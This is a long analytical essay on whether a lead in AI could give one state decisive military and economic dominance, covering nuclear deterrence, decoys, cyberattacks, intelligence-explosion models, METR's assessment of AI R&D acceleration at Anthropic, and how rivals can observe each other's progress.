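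B could also try to deceive the satellite, and AI might help. The political scientist Edward Geist makes this argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book on AI and nuclear war. Karadeniz's (2025) review highlights his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked images, false signals and radar deception to mislead an opponent. If such systems improve faster than surveillance does, better AI could leave A less certain about B's forces than it is now. Nuclear deterrence might then hold because of AI, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes.

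Geist also claims that combining data from many kinds of sensor to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a useful time. Fearon reports this claim with approval, but Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far. The caution is sensible, because a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases, and an attacker needs to solve only the case it faces. Geist's argument about deception doesn't depend on the problem being intractable. It requires only that B can add false signals as fast as A learns to recognise them.

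Iskander Rehman, who wrote the Modern War Institute essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, agrees that AI may help the side hiding its forces as much as the side looking for them. Underwater drones could imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine, for example, and both sides in Ukraine already use decoys that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. Rehman expects the contest to speed up, and any decisive lead to be brief and hard to assess at the time. A brief lead is less useful to A, which needs time to plan and order a strike, but B would find it harder to tell when it was in danger.

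Decoys use up A's weapons as well as confusing it. Suppose B deploys nine convincing decoys for each of its 100 launchers. If A has enough warheads to hit all 1,000 targets, the decoys don't improve any real launcher's chance of survival, but A must pay for ten times as many attacks. If A has warheads for only half the targets, its chance of destroying any particular launcher cannot exceed 50%, however good its missiles are.

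Many of B's countermeasures wouldn't require equally advanced AI. In the interview, Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting, and Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster. B could also choose weapons that missile defences don't cover. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, and Fearon attributes this partly to Russian worries about American missile defence.

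### Whether countermeasures can keep up

The last column of the table shows what B gains by expanding its forces. A strike that destroys each weapon with probability 0.999 has a 90% chance of eliminating 100 weapons but only a 37% chance of eliminating 1,000. To restore its earlier odds, A must cut its failure rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. If A halves its failure rate every year, that takes about three years and four months.

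The expansion is useful only if B can complete it before A can defeat its forces. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that strategic forces usually change slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. They conclude that if AI greatly accelerates science, a state with such timetables might be unable to stay ahead of new ways to defeat its forces.

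B would have to rely on faster measures while it built new weapons. It could disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea within days or weeks, but it could do this only once and would then have to keep them deployed. Winter-Levy accepts that A might have a temporary advantage if its technology improved faster than B adapted. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The United States could never destroy the whole Soviet arsenal this way, but the episode shows that a nuclear power can be slow to fix a serious weakness.

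The odds in the table also depend on each weapon surviving or failing independently. Suppose instead that A has found a method of tracking all of B's launchers. There is a 90% chance that the method works perfectly, and a 10% chance that B has discovered it and can save half its weapons. On average, A still destroys 95% of them, but its chance of destroying all 100 is 90%, compared with 0.6% if the failures were independent. Adding 900 launchers of the same kind wouldn't help B, because the same method would find them too.

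Correlated failures are dangerous for A as well. In this example, when the method fails, 50 weapons survive instead of the five A would expect on average. Even if every missile and sensor is 99.9% reliable, a 20% chance that the whole plan rests on a mistake limits A's chance of success to at most 80%.

B can guard against a shared weakness by keeping different kinds of weapons, so that A needs several breakthroughs at once. This is one reason why the United States keeps bombers as well as missiles in silos and on submarines. Generous and colleagues likewise favour preparing many different ways to retaliate over only protecting existing forces. They think the United States could probably always keep some means of inflicting unacceptable damage, though at the risk of a destabilising arms race. They have in mind a country with excellent AI of its own, so their conclusion may not apply to one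 that is far behind.

A very large lead in AI would weaken the countermeasures argument further. Pimpale expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next. The leader might also find a method that nobody has foreseen. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the 1994 to 2016 rate of progress, researchers would not have predicted the shapes of complex proteins as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did around 2020 until the 2070s. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years or more, but an equally careful forecast about protein prediction would have been wrong by half a century.

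But protein prediction was an unusually favourable problem, because the researchers had plenty of data, could check their answers and faced no opponent. Someone looking for submarines has little data from real operations and an opponent who works to corrupt it. The countermeasures argument is convincing if B is months behind and paying attention. If A's effective lead grows to many years, B has to rely on physics, redundancy and simple precautions, and there is much less evidence that these would be enough.

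These precautions carry risks. A state that drives its launchers faster, or lets junior commanders decide when to fire, makes accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident in their second-strike forces to be more willing to use AI in ways that could escalate a war at machine speed.

### Cyberattacks and wonder weapons

A cyberattack could bypass much of this competition because it needs no new satellites, interceptors or submarines. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned the US Senate that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives whoever has it first a decisive military advantage. His example is a system that finds and exploits weaknesses so well that it can carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack.

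That would be a great advantage, but B could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To prevent this, A would have to break into B's nuclear command system, the network through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten this system, and the hardest to assess. Cyberattack is also the threat most likely to make many weapons fail together. If all of B's launchers depend on the same software, a single flaw could disable them all, however many B has.

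States have prepared for the loss of their command systems. According to Lalwani, the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leadership was dead. A would have to get past these arrangements without being able to test its malware on the real networks. It would probably also need to stay inside those networks for a long time, and B might interpret any intrusion it found as the start of an attack.

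Fearon argues that a cyberattack on command systems would disable them only temporarily, so A would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow B's government. If the cyberattack destroyed the weapons themselves, B might need longer to recover, but could in principle rebuild. A temporary failure could still be enough if A combined it with other attacks. If B's leaders could not issue orders for an hour, A would have an hour to destroy launchers that would otherwise have fired. B can reduce the danger by isolating its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks, which Fearon recommends, and by running different software on different parts of them.

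### Small advantages in conventional war

In a war without nuclear weapons, state A wouldn't have to destroy every target, and a small advantage in quality could decide the outcome. The engineer Frederick Lanchester showed how in the early twentieth century. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units each side has left, and suppose each of A's units destroys *a* enemy units per day and each of B's destroys *b*. Then side A loses *bB* units a day and side B loses *aA*. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives from these two equations that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle. Each side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law".

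If sides A and B each start with 1,000 equally good units, they wipe each other out. If A's units are 10% more effective, A has √(1,000² − 1,000²/1.1), or about 300, units left when B has none. With a 1% edge, A has about 100 left. A modest improvement in software could turn a draw into a complete victory, and A could take its surviving units into the next battle.

The same law favours numbers over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* cites an example from a report by RAND, an American research organisation. Germany's Second World War jet fighter, the Me 262, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, but by the square law three times as many Mustangs would have matched a force of Me 262s. The RAND analysts think nine to one is probably about the largest edge in quality any state can get over a sophisticated opponent.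 If so, a rival with more factories could make up for weaker AI by building more drones.

Real battles fit the square law poorly. It assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy unit and that both sides fight continuously. If they fire blindly into an area, strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square, and a 10% edge leaves the winner with only about 91 units. MacKay reports that neither version matches the records of Kursk or the Ardennes well. When researchers fitted a more flexible formula, its exponents varied so much from battle to battle that MacKay calls such models "of little use in advance prediction". *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which attackers suffered more casualties as they increased their numbers relative to the defenders, the opposite of what the square law implies. Doubling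 the ratio raised their losses by about 60%.

Analysts still widely use Lanchester's equations in combat simulation, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). The equations can help show how a small difference might matter. But B cannot use them to work out how much better A's AI would have to be to win a war, and B couldn't learn from a single lost battle whether A had passed that point.

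Fearon thinks AI will probably favour the defender on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. An early user could still win local victories, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon sees a larger risk if one side could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other's military communications. That would greatly help its conventional forces until the other side recovered. Mitre expects adoption to matter more than invention. A state that reorganises its forces around AI may gain more than the one that first develops it, so the military balance could shift well after a breakthrough.

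### Dominance without a disarming strike

A would not need a disarming strike to defeat a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, and a large enough conventional or cyber advantage might be sufficient. A could also use such an advantage against B in a conflict over something that B valued too little to risk a nuclear war, such as a remote piece of territory.

Making B give up something vital would be much harder. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks that in a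 world without nuclear weapons, North Korea would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power.

Near-perfect missile defence would remove that protection without a first strike, but A would then have to stop B's entire arsenal instead of the few weapons that survived a strike. Against 1,000 warheads, a defence with a 99.9% chance of stopping each one would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all, and B could still use other means of delivery.

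A might also try to get its way through economic pressure, propaganda or attacks on civilian networks. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create new forms of power that work around nuclear weapons, but thinks such methods have a very mixed record at best against nuclear-armed states. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

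## Can a small lead in AI grow too large to close?

State B's countermeasures work best if B is only months behind state A, so B's safety depends partly on whether A's lead stays that short. Leads in technology have usually shrunk as rivals copied the leader. AI might be different, because a state can use better AI to build still better AI, and the leader would be the first to benefit.

### What a three-month lag means

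Suppose B follows the same path as A, three months later. Under exponential growth, capability multiplies by the same factor every three months. If it doubles every six months, A is always about 1.4 times as capable as B.

Under faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, capability might be proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Capability then doubles between 24 and 12 months before *T*, again by six months before, and again by three. Since B has the capability A had three months earlier, A is 1 + 3/(*T* − *t*) times as capable as B, with time in months.

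| Time left before *T* | A's capability relative to B's, exponential growth | A's capability relative to B's, faster-than-exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1 week | 1.4 | 14 |

The gap in the last column is smaller than the gap under exponential growth until about seven months before *T*. B could compare the two countries' systems for more than a year and find nothing alarming.

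No real process reaches *T*. Chips can do only so many calculations a second, experiments and training runs take time, and researchers use up the easiest improvements first. Growth therefore slows at some point, and B then closes the gap in capability because it stays the same length of time behind A. If A's systems became 1,000 times as capable in three months and then stopped improving, they would be 1,000 times as capable as B's at the end of those three months, and B would draw level three months later. A would have only until then to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage.

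The lag itself grows if A speeds up and B doesn't. If A moves at twice B's pace for a year, a three-month lead becomes a 15-month lead, measured by how long B would need at its own pace to reach A's level. If A sped up because its AI is better, B will get the same boost when its own AI is as good. But if A sped up because of something B can't get, such as chips, B may never catch up.

### Whether progress speeds up or slows down

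In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine what would happen if AI systems took over all the work of AI research. Better AI would supply more research labour, which would produce better AI, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software here means everything except chips, including algorithms and training data.

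If AI does all the research, better software means more research gets done each month. When *r* is above 1, each doubling in efficiency increases the pace of research by more than it increases the research needed for the next doubling, so the doublings speed up. When *r* is below 1, they slow down. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The table below applies the rule to values in that range. It assumes the first doubling takes a month, B is three months behind A on the same path, and software is still far from any limit.

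| *r* | Time A needs for ten doublings | A's capability relative to B's at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 1,500 years | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 25 months | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 8 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | about 70 |
| 3.6 | 2.5 months | more than 1,000 |

Raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 turns a small gap into a seventyfold one. Nobody can yet measure *r* that precisely, and the existing estimates come from periods when people did the research.

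Davidson and Houlden's simulation has two other main inputs: how much full automation speeds up software progress at the start (2 to 32 times), and how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits (another 6 to 16 factors of ten). They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years' progress, at recent rates, happens within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' progress does. In the central case, there is a large burst of progress that then fades. In reply to a reader, one of them accepted that the limits are much more uncertain than the simulation's range reflected, and that a wider range would make very large bursts more likely.

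Two bottlenecks could slow the loop even if *r* is high. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around both. For example, a developer whose methods became four times as efficient could use half the gain to train a better model and the other half to halve its training time.

Experiments are harder to speed up. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and is proportional to the square root of each. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power then gives only about 3.2 times the output. The gain is smaller still if some of the work can't be sped up at all. Thomas Kwa of METR considers researchers who spend half their time on coding and half on other work. If the other half is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding can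 at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI may take over the other work too.

The loop may also extend beyond software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two further loops, one in which AI improves chip design and another in which it expands chip production. A loop in software alone could run inside one company's data centres within months, and would favour whoever was ahead when it began. Expanding production requires building factories and power plants, which takes longer and favours countries with a strong industrial base. If A leads in software and B in manufacturing, slower, industrial acceleration would give B a better chance of catching up.

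### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that such a loop has started comes from Anthropic. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

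The estimate rests largely on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic's own figure, which left out METR's newest data, was 1.7.

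METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Rodriguez notes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave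 those answers very little weight.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have METR's judgement but only part of the evidence behind it, which is especially a problem for a foreign government.

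Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

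METR thinks the change may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. In a May review of an earlier report, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

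### Weeks, months or years

Cotra, who works at METR and did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in the effective amount of labour. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each contributes half, software progress has to triple to double the total, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If software progress depends equally on labour and experiments, effective labour must rise by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months requires even more labour, and Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase.

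Forecasts diverge from there. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Most forecasters had expected these developments to take much longer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

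Anthropic's index doesn't yet show whether progress keeps accelerating or sped up only once. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and then held steady, growth would still be exponential, and once a rival on the same path had made the same change, the ratio between the two would stay constant. If growth were faster than exponential, the line on the graph would keep getting steeper. Cotra replies that even holding a faster pace constant requires more and more help from AI, so the feedback loop may be strengthening even if the line doesn't steepen.

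METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. As McCandlish pointed out, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Until it can, people's working hours limit how fast the loop can run. The evidence makes it hard to rule out Bostrom's scenario, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks, but it better supports a substantial acceleration over months or a few years. Because the evidence comes from one company, it can't show whether the gap between the United States and China is growing.

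### When economic feedback widens a lead

A leader could also pull away without AI that builds its own successors. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND, Sytsma models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it. He measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so a gap widens only if the leader's percentage growth rate is higher than the follower's.

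The gaps affect one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and diffusion work against this. If hardware is plentiful, and leaving out constant terms, two equations describe what happens to the quality gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*:

- rate of change of *x* = λₓ*x* + β*z*
- rate of change of *z* = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*

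When λₓ and λ_z are negative, each gap would close without the other. The terms β and ρ measure how strongly each gap widens the other. Both gaps shrink if βρ is less than λₓλ_z and grow if it is more. Suppose the two gaps start equal and each would shrink by 20% a year without the other. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10% a year, even though imitation is as strong as before. A positive λₓ means that better AI directly speeds up AI progress, as in an intelligence explosion, and then the gaps widen whatever the other values are.

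A hardware shortage holds the leader back at first, because the leader can't deploy more AI than its chips and power supply allow. But if its extra income lets it buy chips faster than the follower can, the shortage starts to protect its lead. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. AI companies show signs of such reinvestment. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold, and noted that more revenue pays for more computing power. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep up that rate.

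Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still widening. This happened in 40% to 60% of runs, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of those cases, AI was directly speeding up AI progress. Only 82 runs reached that point through economic feedback alone, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. A few runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

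These percentages are shares of the assumptions that Sytsma chose to test, so they aren't probabilities. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can control it, and it leaves out alliances and other states. A hundredfold income gap also doesn't amount to strategic dominance, since North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite facing a far larger gap.

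The results on timing are more useful to a follower. Sytsma tested policies that the follower adopts only once the income gap has become obvious. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, because the feedback had a smaller gap to build on. The cause of the gap mattered as much as the timing. When the leader's income was already five times the follower's, slowing the leader's research and restricting its ability to expand prevented the hundredfold gap in over 90% of cases driven by economic feedback, but in only 12% of cases driven by an intelligence explosion.

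### How followers catch up

Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery to itself, and the United States lost its early dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025, DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released R1, which appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma warns that an efficient model can close a gap in quality but doesn't give its developer the data centres to run the model for millions of users.

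One reason followers catch up is that being first costs more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. If each further step costs ten times as much as the last, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget will be only one step behind. If the returns from better algorithms diminish less steeply, a leader that used AI to improve its algorithms could still pull away.

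A follower can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, often simply by paying for access to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that companies have already accused competitors of doing this. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If A keeps each new model to itself for three months, even a rival that copies it perfectly and instantly on release will be three months behind, and on the faster-than-exponential path those three months will amount to a growing gap in capability. The three unreleased models in METR's assessment suggest that such delays are already normal.

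B could get around this by stealing A's best internal model, which would bring it level with A at once. But if B had only a tenth of A's chips, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments, and would fall behind again unless it could steal the next model too. B might not need to take a whole model, since a description of A's training methods would also help, and B's scientists might be able to improve on it. Anthropic wanted to protect this kind of knowledge with its redactions.

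A leader may give up part of its lead to prevent theft or accidents. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its work on keeping models under control. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably erased much of a lead of several months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but if the delay makes theft harder, it could make the remaining lead last longer. A rival would have to take Anthropic's word that the delay happened.

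These ways of catching up explain why leads in AI have been short so far. But a leader that feared being overtaken could make them harder by publishing less research, limiting public access to its models, tightening security and restricting the supply of chips. Copying will probably work less well for B as the stakes rise, although theft will remain possible for some time.

### Why no single step may be decisive

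If AI develops so continuously that dominance requires a lead of many levels of capability, such as the 15 in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, B can prevent A's dominance without matching every new system immediately, as long as it doesn't fall that far behind. A also gains much less from reaching any particular milestone first.

How easily B could fall that far behind depends on how capability grows. Suppose each level is a doubling of capability. If capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), a three-month lag puts B two levels behind one month before *T*, but B does not fall 15 levels behind until about four minutes before *T*. A real process would have slowed long before then. In the earlier table, with *r* at 1.2, B is about six levels behind when A completes its tenth doubling. For B to fall 15 levels behind at that rate, its lag would probably have to grow beyond three months,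 perhaps because A had cut off its chips or stopped releasing models. A three-month lag could be enough by itself only near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

The continuity argument is more persuasive about AI in general than about its military uses. An improvement no larger than any other could still raise A's chance of destroying each of B's weapons from 99% to 99.9%, or make interceptors cheaper than missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this, accepting that a lead might undermine nuclear deterrence by giving access to new kinds of weapons. But the level of AI A needs for such a gain also depends on B's forces. If B spreads its launchers more widely or adds decoys, A may reach the level it was aiming for and still need to go several levels higher.

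## How much can a rival see of the other side's progress?

State B can see State A buying chips and building data centres long before this leads to better AI, but B learns little from this about how good that AI will be. A finished model is much better evidence, but B may not see one until A has been using it for months.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

Chip purchases are one of the earliest signs. B can trace them through trade records, factory output and company accounts, often before A starts using the chips. The purchases indicate that A plans to do more computing, but not for what purpose. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives an example in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. B could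 also underestimate A's progress, because smuggled chips don't appear in trade records.

Data centres are hard to hide. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that the largest ones need too much space and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Satellite images can therefore show their construction, but not what the computers inside are doing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has its own recognisable facilities. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need deep access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

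B can estimate from A's electricity use how many chips A is running, but not what they are used for. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site using 150 megawatts is running about 100,000 chips. Suppose A raises the share of those chips used for AI research from a tenth to four-tenths, and uses the rest to serve customers. Its computing power for research quadruples while its electricity use stays the same. Automated AI research could begin in earnest this way, and B would see no change from outside. B might hear customers complain about slower service or higher prices, but growing demand would cause the same complaints.

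Better methods are just as hard to see. If A's training methods become three times as efficient, 100,000 chips can do what previously took 300,000. Arnold therefore wants intelligence services to track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as they track hardware. B would have to learn about these advances from people or documents.

### Staff, papers and products

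Job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers can show what a company is planning months before it has results. This works as long as the company needs more people to do more research. If AI does the research, the company can do more of it without hiring anyone, and a shrinking staff might mean either that a project is failing or that the company has automated it.

Scientific papers give B the most detail about A's methods, but they appear only after the work is done. The company also decides which results to publish, and it has the most reason to withhold those with military value. B therefore sees a biased sample, and the bias gets worse as A's discoveries become more dangerous.

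B can test a model that A has released to learn the minimum A can do. But B can't tell how old the model is, since a company may hold one back for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The public version may also be weaker than the one A uses. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first.

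A long gap between releases is also ambiguous, because A might be struggling, taking extra care over safety, or waiting for its government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not published its framework for such decisions as of October.

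Test scores allow the most direct comparison between countries, although they can badly misstate what a model can do in practice. B also has to consider who reports them. A company about to sell shares has reason to exaggerate its progress, while a government that fears sabotage benefits from seeming less advanced than it is. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. B can check claims about a released model by testing it, but not claims about a model A has kept to itself.

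### How far behind is China?

In 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney thought the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, an estimate that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Analysts usually measure this gap by taking a new Chinese model, finding the first American model that was equally good, and counting the months between their releases. In January 2026, Epoch AI did this with an index that combines many tests. It found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

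In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and several American models on 19 sets of tests. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

These two results are compatible, but they are hard to compare because one is in months and the other in tasks solved. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about how fast the leader is improving. Suppose A's models can do tasks four times as long as B's can. B is 14 months behind if task length doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, but about seven months behind if it doubles every 3.6 months, the latest estimate. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI's figures imply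 that a comparison based on hacking would show a larger gap than one based on general knowledge, and a rival worried about its military networks should care more about hacking.

Both estimates also leave out unreleased models. If American companies use their best models internally for three months before release and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, a measured gap of seven months is really ten. If both sides wait three months, the measured gap is correct. A follower can also make the gap look smaller by training its models specifically for well-known tests.

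The United States can measure the public part of this gap more easily than China can. Leading Chinese companies increasingly let anyone download their models, as Arnold points out, whereas the best American models are available only through their developers' services. But he thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate, so the United States may know less about what they have not released.

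### The surprise of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 many American observers found that they had misjudged the gap between American and Chinese AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, as investors wondered whether leading AI still required so many chips. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers, according to a passage from *The Cipher Brief* that Arnold quotes. *The Cipher Brief* inferred that the intelligence agencies had not given a proper warning.

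Yet much of the evidence had been public. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model, with test scores, in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report describing its methods. The report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people still compared the figure with the far larger budgets of American companies.

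Later analysis made R1 look less like a break with the past. Before the end of January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the industry's usual progress. Amodei had reasons to play down a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip export controls. But DeepSeek's own report supports his point about cost, and a lag of seven to ten months is consistent with Epoch AI's later estimate.

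Arnold uses R1 to show that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. The case partly supports this, because DeepSeek did more with its hardware than many observers expected. It is weaker evidence that rivals cannot see such progress. An analyst who had read DeepSeek's December report closely would have had several weeks' notice. Those who had not done so underestimated DeepSeek at first and then, within days, mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of catching up.

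### Arnold's objections and the reply

Arnold's article critiques MAIM, a proposed policy of deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. A state can follow this policy only if it knows when a rival's project has become dangerous. Arnold argues that this is hard to know because the signs are unreliable, AI may advance faster than intelligence services can report, and the work takes place in many laboratories. Arnold adds that the spying could itself cause a conflict.

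He argues that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals had a clear picture. If B needs two months to collect reports and another two to check them, it has two months left to act when a change takes six months, but a change that takes three months is over before B has finished checking.

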